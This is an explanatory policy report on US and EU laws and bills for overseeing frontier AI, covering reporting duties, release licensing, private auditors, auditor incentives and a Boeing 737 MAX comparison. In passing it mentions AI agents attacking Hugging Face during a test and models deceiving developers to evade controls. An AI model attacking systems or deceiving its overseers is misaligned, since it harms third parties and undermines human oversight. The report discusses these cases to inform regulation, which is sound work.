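In early December 2026, no American law required a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. Some states required safety plans and incident reports, while the European Union could order a company to withdraw a model. Several proposals in Congress would go further than either the state or EU rules.

The weakest outside bodies only receive reports. Stronger ones can inspect a developer, set a model's tier, order corrections, block a release, or stop training and internal use.

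| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | What an outside body can do, or could do under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force, with enforcement powers over general-purpose models since August 2026 | Demand documents, test a model, set its tier, order corrections or withdrawal, and impose fines |
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Receive safety plans and incident reports, and seek penalties |
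| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Receive safety plans and incident reports, and seek penalties |
| Illinois SB 315 | Enacted, with audits from 2028 | Audit a developer's compliance every year |
| California SB 813 (first 2025 version) | Not in force | Approve private bodies that certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits |
| California AB 1405 (2025 version) | Not in force | Keep a public register of AI auditors and receive complaints about them |
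| Great American AI Act | Discussion draft, since split up | Receive reports, license private auditors and impose penalties |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Proposed | License private auditors and block dangerous models |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Set standards, test models before internal use or release, block releases and limit the pace of development |
| MONITOR Act | Proposed | Approve or refuse each advanced model before release |

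### From reports to a veto

California's SB 53 applies most strictly to companies that train very large models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a safety plan, and must normally report critical incidents within 15 days. They must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The state can penalise a company for breaking its plan, but it can't reject the plan as too weak. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.002% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

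New York's law is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has added annual independent audits starting in 2028, according to Tam's *United States*.

The European Commission has much stronger powers. It can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to test it, and it can place a model in the "systemic risk" tier even if its training used less computation than the usual threshold. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict the model or withdraw it. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU law does not require approval before release, and it exempts research and development before a model goes on the market, so the Commission will usually act after people have started using a model.

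Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act in June. It would have required private auditors to examine the largest developers twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). It would also have barred states for three years from regulating how developers build models. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the bill the best federal safety framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought that overriding state laws would make it harmful on balance.

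The sponsors moved the main safety rules into the FRONTIER Act, which they introduced on 23 July. As introduced, the bill would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026)). In November Trahan proposed a revision that would let states keep stronger protections.

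In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three main bills now before Congress. The act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal use and before release. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISI, could limit how fast a company's models improve and require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think CAISI could use these powers to ban fully automated AI research.

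The SAFE AI Act would let the commerce secretary issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the act's other measures would take effect only after 18 months. An 18-month delay starting in June 2025 would have ended in December 2026, after Mythos Preview, the Hugging Face attack and Astra.

#### Gaps in the definitions

The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or shut down a system, with fines of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. But Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that companies offer to others, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The bill might not have applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, because the attack happened during a test and used an unreleased model.

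FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the Great American AI Act's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the states' definitions in one way, because it did not require that anyone had been harmed. But it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

#### Will any of the bills pass?

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, but President Trump has opposed rules that might slow the industry and could veto a bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats. If everyone voted, overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so Democrats would need up to 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators.

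California may act sooner. Its governor has recommended giving the state authority to order an emergency shutdown and to cap the computing power that companies let AI systems use for AI research. The incoming governor has promised to follow through, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. A state senator also plans a bill that would require major developers to devote a set share of their research to safety and have an independent party verify it (KALW's *California lawmaker to introduce bill establishing safeguards for AI* (2026)).

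### Licensing step by step

Under Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and private organisations would do the testing. The American AI Security Act, a House bill from November, shows how a review before release could work, although it stops short of a full licence. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes the process:

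1. A developer starts the process when it wants to release a covered model for the first time, or deploy one after substantial changes.
2. It gives the NSA access to the model and information about its training, safety tests and planned release.
3. The review covers abilities that could help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. It takes up to 30 days, with a possible extension of another 30.
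4. The developer generally has to carry out the NSA's recommendations before it can deploy the model.
5. If the government misses its deadline, the developer may deploy the model anyway.

Treating an agency's silence as approval protects developers from waiting indefinitely, but an understaffed agency could let a dangerous model through. Requiring explicit approval would keep a model off the market until the agency acted, even if the delay were only due to a lack of staff. US drug law uses both approaches. A company can normally start testing a new drug on people 30 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration objects, but it can't sell the drug without the agency's approval. For AI, silence could similarly allow a small trial with vetted users but not a general release.

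A developer that loses also needs a way to appeal. Companies can usually challenge a federal agency's decision under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn arbitrary decisions. That right would give developers more protection than Anthropic had when the government suspended its models in June. But a court case can take longer than a model stays competitive, so an appeal to a panel of technical experts with a 30-day deadline would be a more useful first step.

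#### The case for a licence

A licence works before harm happens, which matters most for open-weight models. It also binds every developer in the country, including the less careful rivals that Anthropic cited when it dropped its pledge to pause. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff similarly argues that the profit motive and a worldwide "collective action problem" make voluntary safeguards inadequate.

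Developers have not always opposed licensing. Around the time of the first international AI safety summit in 2023, OpenAI called for licensing of powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*. The debate later shifted towards published safety plans.

#### Dean Ball's objections

Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, objects that a single licensing body could not cover a technology with so many uses. The same model might draft contracts, tutor children and look for faults in a power station, and no agency is expert in all of these. He also thinks such a body would concentrate too much power.

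His first objection is strongest against a licence that covers everything a model can do. A review limited to cyberattack, weapons and loss of control needs much narrower expertise, just as a nuclear regulator doesn't have to understand every use of electricity.

The concentration of power is harder to deal with. An official who can refuse a licence can punish a company for its politics, or delay its application to help a rival. Published criteria, written reasons, deadlines and appeals would make such abuse harder to commit and easier to notice, but would not prevent it completely. Classified criteria would undo much of this protection.

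Both objections apply even more strongly to licensing whole companies. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed charters that AI companies would have to renew every ten years, with Congress approving any company worth at least $1 billion. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that her framework does not define "AI company". A charter could set conditions for internal use, which a licence tied to release would not cover. But each congressional vote on a company would attract intense lobbying.

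### Private auditors and regulatory markets

Governments can delegate the checking to private auditors. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license these auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to assess developers.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a more ambitious version in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a maximum rate of accidents, and license private regulators that could show their methods would achieve them. Each developer would have to buy oversight from a licensed regulator of its choice. The government would monitor the results and could suspend or withdraw a regulator's licence.

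Competition could lead to better tests, and private regulators could pay salaries that attract people from AI companies. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, argues that fixed rules can't keep up with AI. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, he called for verifiers who are accountable for real-world outcomes.

Outcomes are a poor way to judge private regulators when the harm they are meant to prevent is a rare catastrophe. Suppose one regulator's clients have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, and a careless regulator's clients have a 1 in 100 chance. The careless regulator still has a 95% chance of going five years without a disaster. The government would have to judge regulators by near misses and by repeating some of their tests, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them.

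#### Who pays the auditor?

Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid credit rating agencies to rate their mortgage securities, which gave the agencies a reason to be lenient. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006, according to the US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission.

The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment with 473 industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) compared the usual system, in which each plant chose and paid its pollution auditor, with one in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors in the second system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard, and the plants they audited reduced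 their pollution.

The same approach could work for AI. Developers would pay a fee to the regulator, which would choose the auditor and repeat some of the auditor's work. Anthropic took a weaker approach in a draft bill it gave to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) says the bill would let developers pay their own evaluators as long as payment did not depend on the results. This would rule out an open bribe, but an evaluator might still worry that an unfavorable result would lose it next year's contract.

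Developers who choose their own auditors can also shop for a lenient one. Suppose a model should fail its audit, but each auditor has an independent 20% chance of passing it. If the developer can try five auditors and publish only the best result, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

#### What may the auditor see?

An auditor that sees only polished reports will mostly learn what the developer wants it to know. It needs access to the model without its safeguards, the original test results and incident logs. It also needs to question staff in private. NetChoice, a technology industry group, objects in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that audits and data-sharing could put companies' trade secrets at risk. This is a real concern, particularly if the same auditor works for several competitors. The auditor could send the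 regulator a full report and publish a shorter one that leaves out trade secrets.

The auditor also needs a standard to judge against. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, so an auditor could find that a company had followed its plan even though the plan was weak. In September, a coalition of advocacy groups asked the Senate to have the government set the standards and to require independent audits (ARI (2026)).

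#### Who can remove its licence?

The body that licenses an auditor should be able to withdraw the licence, but the threat of withdrawal is weak if the auditor is too important to lose. Arthur Andersen's collapse in 2002, after the Enron scandal, left four large accounting firms to audit most of the biggest US companies. Three years later, prosecutors had evidence of crimes at KPMG, one of the four, but settled without seeking a conviction that might have destroyed it.

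AI could have the same problem, because very few organisations can assess a frontier model. A regulator could suspend individual staff, impose fines or stop an auditor from taking new clients before having to close the auditor down.

### When the FAA relied on Boeing

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has long allowed employees of aircraft makers to do part of its certification work. When Boeing developed the 737 MAX, some of its employees approved designs on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid and managed them. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 such employees.

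The new aircraft had a flight-control system called MCAS, which could push its nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time, and false sensor readings led to the crashes of a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful at low speeds. It did not give the FAA a complete and clear account of the changes, so FAA engineers could not properly judge the danger. An international review led by aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had not known enough about how the system worked.

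The House of Representatives' transport committee published its own investigation in September 2020. It quoted a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the responding employees who did work on the FAA's behalf said they felt undue pressure. The committee also found cases where FAA managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request.

Delegation explains only part of what went wrong. After the first crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could have about 15 more fatal accidents over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix MCAS. The FAA could have grounded the aircraft, but it warned pilots and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on new software. The second crash happened three months after the estimate.

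Private AI auditors would be more independent than Boeing's employees were, because the developer would not manage them or decide their promotions. They could still fail in similar ways if a developer changed a model after the audit, described the change incompletely or threatened to hire someone else. A rule requiring a new review after substantial changes helps only if the regulator can find out about those changes.

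Some delegation can still be justified despite this case. Flying on a US airline remains very safe, and the FAA could not do every check itself. In December 2020 Congress kept the system but required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and to review critical design features before delegating their certification. An AI regulator could likewise delegate routine tests but keep control of decisions that could lead to a catastrophe.

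### Dividing the controls

The developer could run the tests, an auditor could repeat some of them, and a regulator could hold the veto. The developer knows the model best, the auditor has less reason to hope for a good result, and the regulator can act on the results of both.

A second test catches more mistakes if the two testers don't share the same weaknesses. Suppose the developer and the auditor each miss a dangerous ability 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, both miss it 4% of the time. But if a flaw in their shared methods misleads both 10% of the time, and their other errors are independent, both miss it about 11% of the time. An auditor should therefore design some of its own tests instead of only rerunning the developer's.

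Senator Maria Cantwell's framework divides the controls further. The government's standards institute, NIST, would write the standards, officials and independent experts would test models continuously, and auditors would verify compliance before release (MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*). NIST would have less reason to hide failures in its standards because others would do the testing.

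The SAFE AI Act relies more on government testers, which may be practical while there are so few frontier developers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that with roughly five developers, government assessments could be faster and more independent than a private auditing industry that would first have to be built.

Dividing control also creates new problems, because each body may assume that another has checked the difficult part, or they may blame one another after an accident. A law could prevent some of this by naming one official who must sign each decision and requiring the auditor to report serious dangers directly to that official. Anthropic's draft would have given evaluators 72 hours after completing an assessment to report an imminent danger. A shorter deadline that started when they discovered the danger would be safer.

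Courts can provide another check. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would give a company a reason to look for dangers that its auditor missed. But the threat of a lawsuit can't fully deter a company from risking a disaster that would cost more than the company is worth, so liability can only supplement a veto.

### Practical limits

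A veto works well only if the people advising on it are competent. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that requiring CAISI to assess models before release would be effective only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up. Representative Josh Gottheimer, who co-sponsors the American AI Security Act, says private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Governments could pay specialists more, or borrow them from universities and companies for a year or two. Borrowed staff would need to stay out of decisions about their former employer.

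Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that it is getting harder to understand why models behave as they do. A regulator may therefore follow every step of an assessment correctly and still approve a dangerous model.

A slow review could leave defenders waiting for the model while open-weight rivals catch up. A 60-day review would use up about half of a four-month lead. Giving trusted users access during the review would reduce this problem. The regulator could also review a developer's security and monitoring in advance, leaving only the new model's abilities to check at the end.

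Developers may try to weaken the rules before they become law. Anthropic's draft AI safety bill would have let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that this could make a dangerous release harder to prevent than it already was. After criticism from safety advocates, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

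On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined much stronger rules. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that they would require risk assessments before training or internal use, let the government block unsafe models, and possibly make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor. The earlier draft still shows why lawmakers should not let one company write the details.

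None of these designs works well for models whose weights are already public. A regulator can forbid companies to offer such a model as a service, but it can't find every private copy. Under a draft law that Ball wrote, anyone who substantially modifies a model's weights would count as the developer of the new version. This would make a company that adapts GLM-5.3 responsible for the result, but criminals who modify the model privately are unlikely to apply for a licence.
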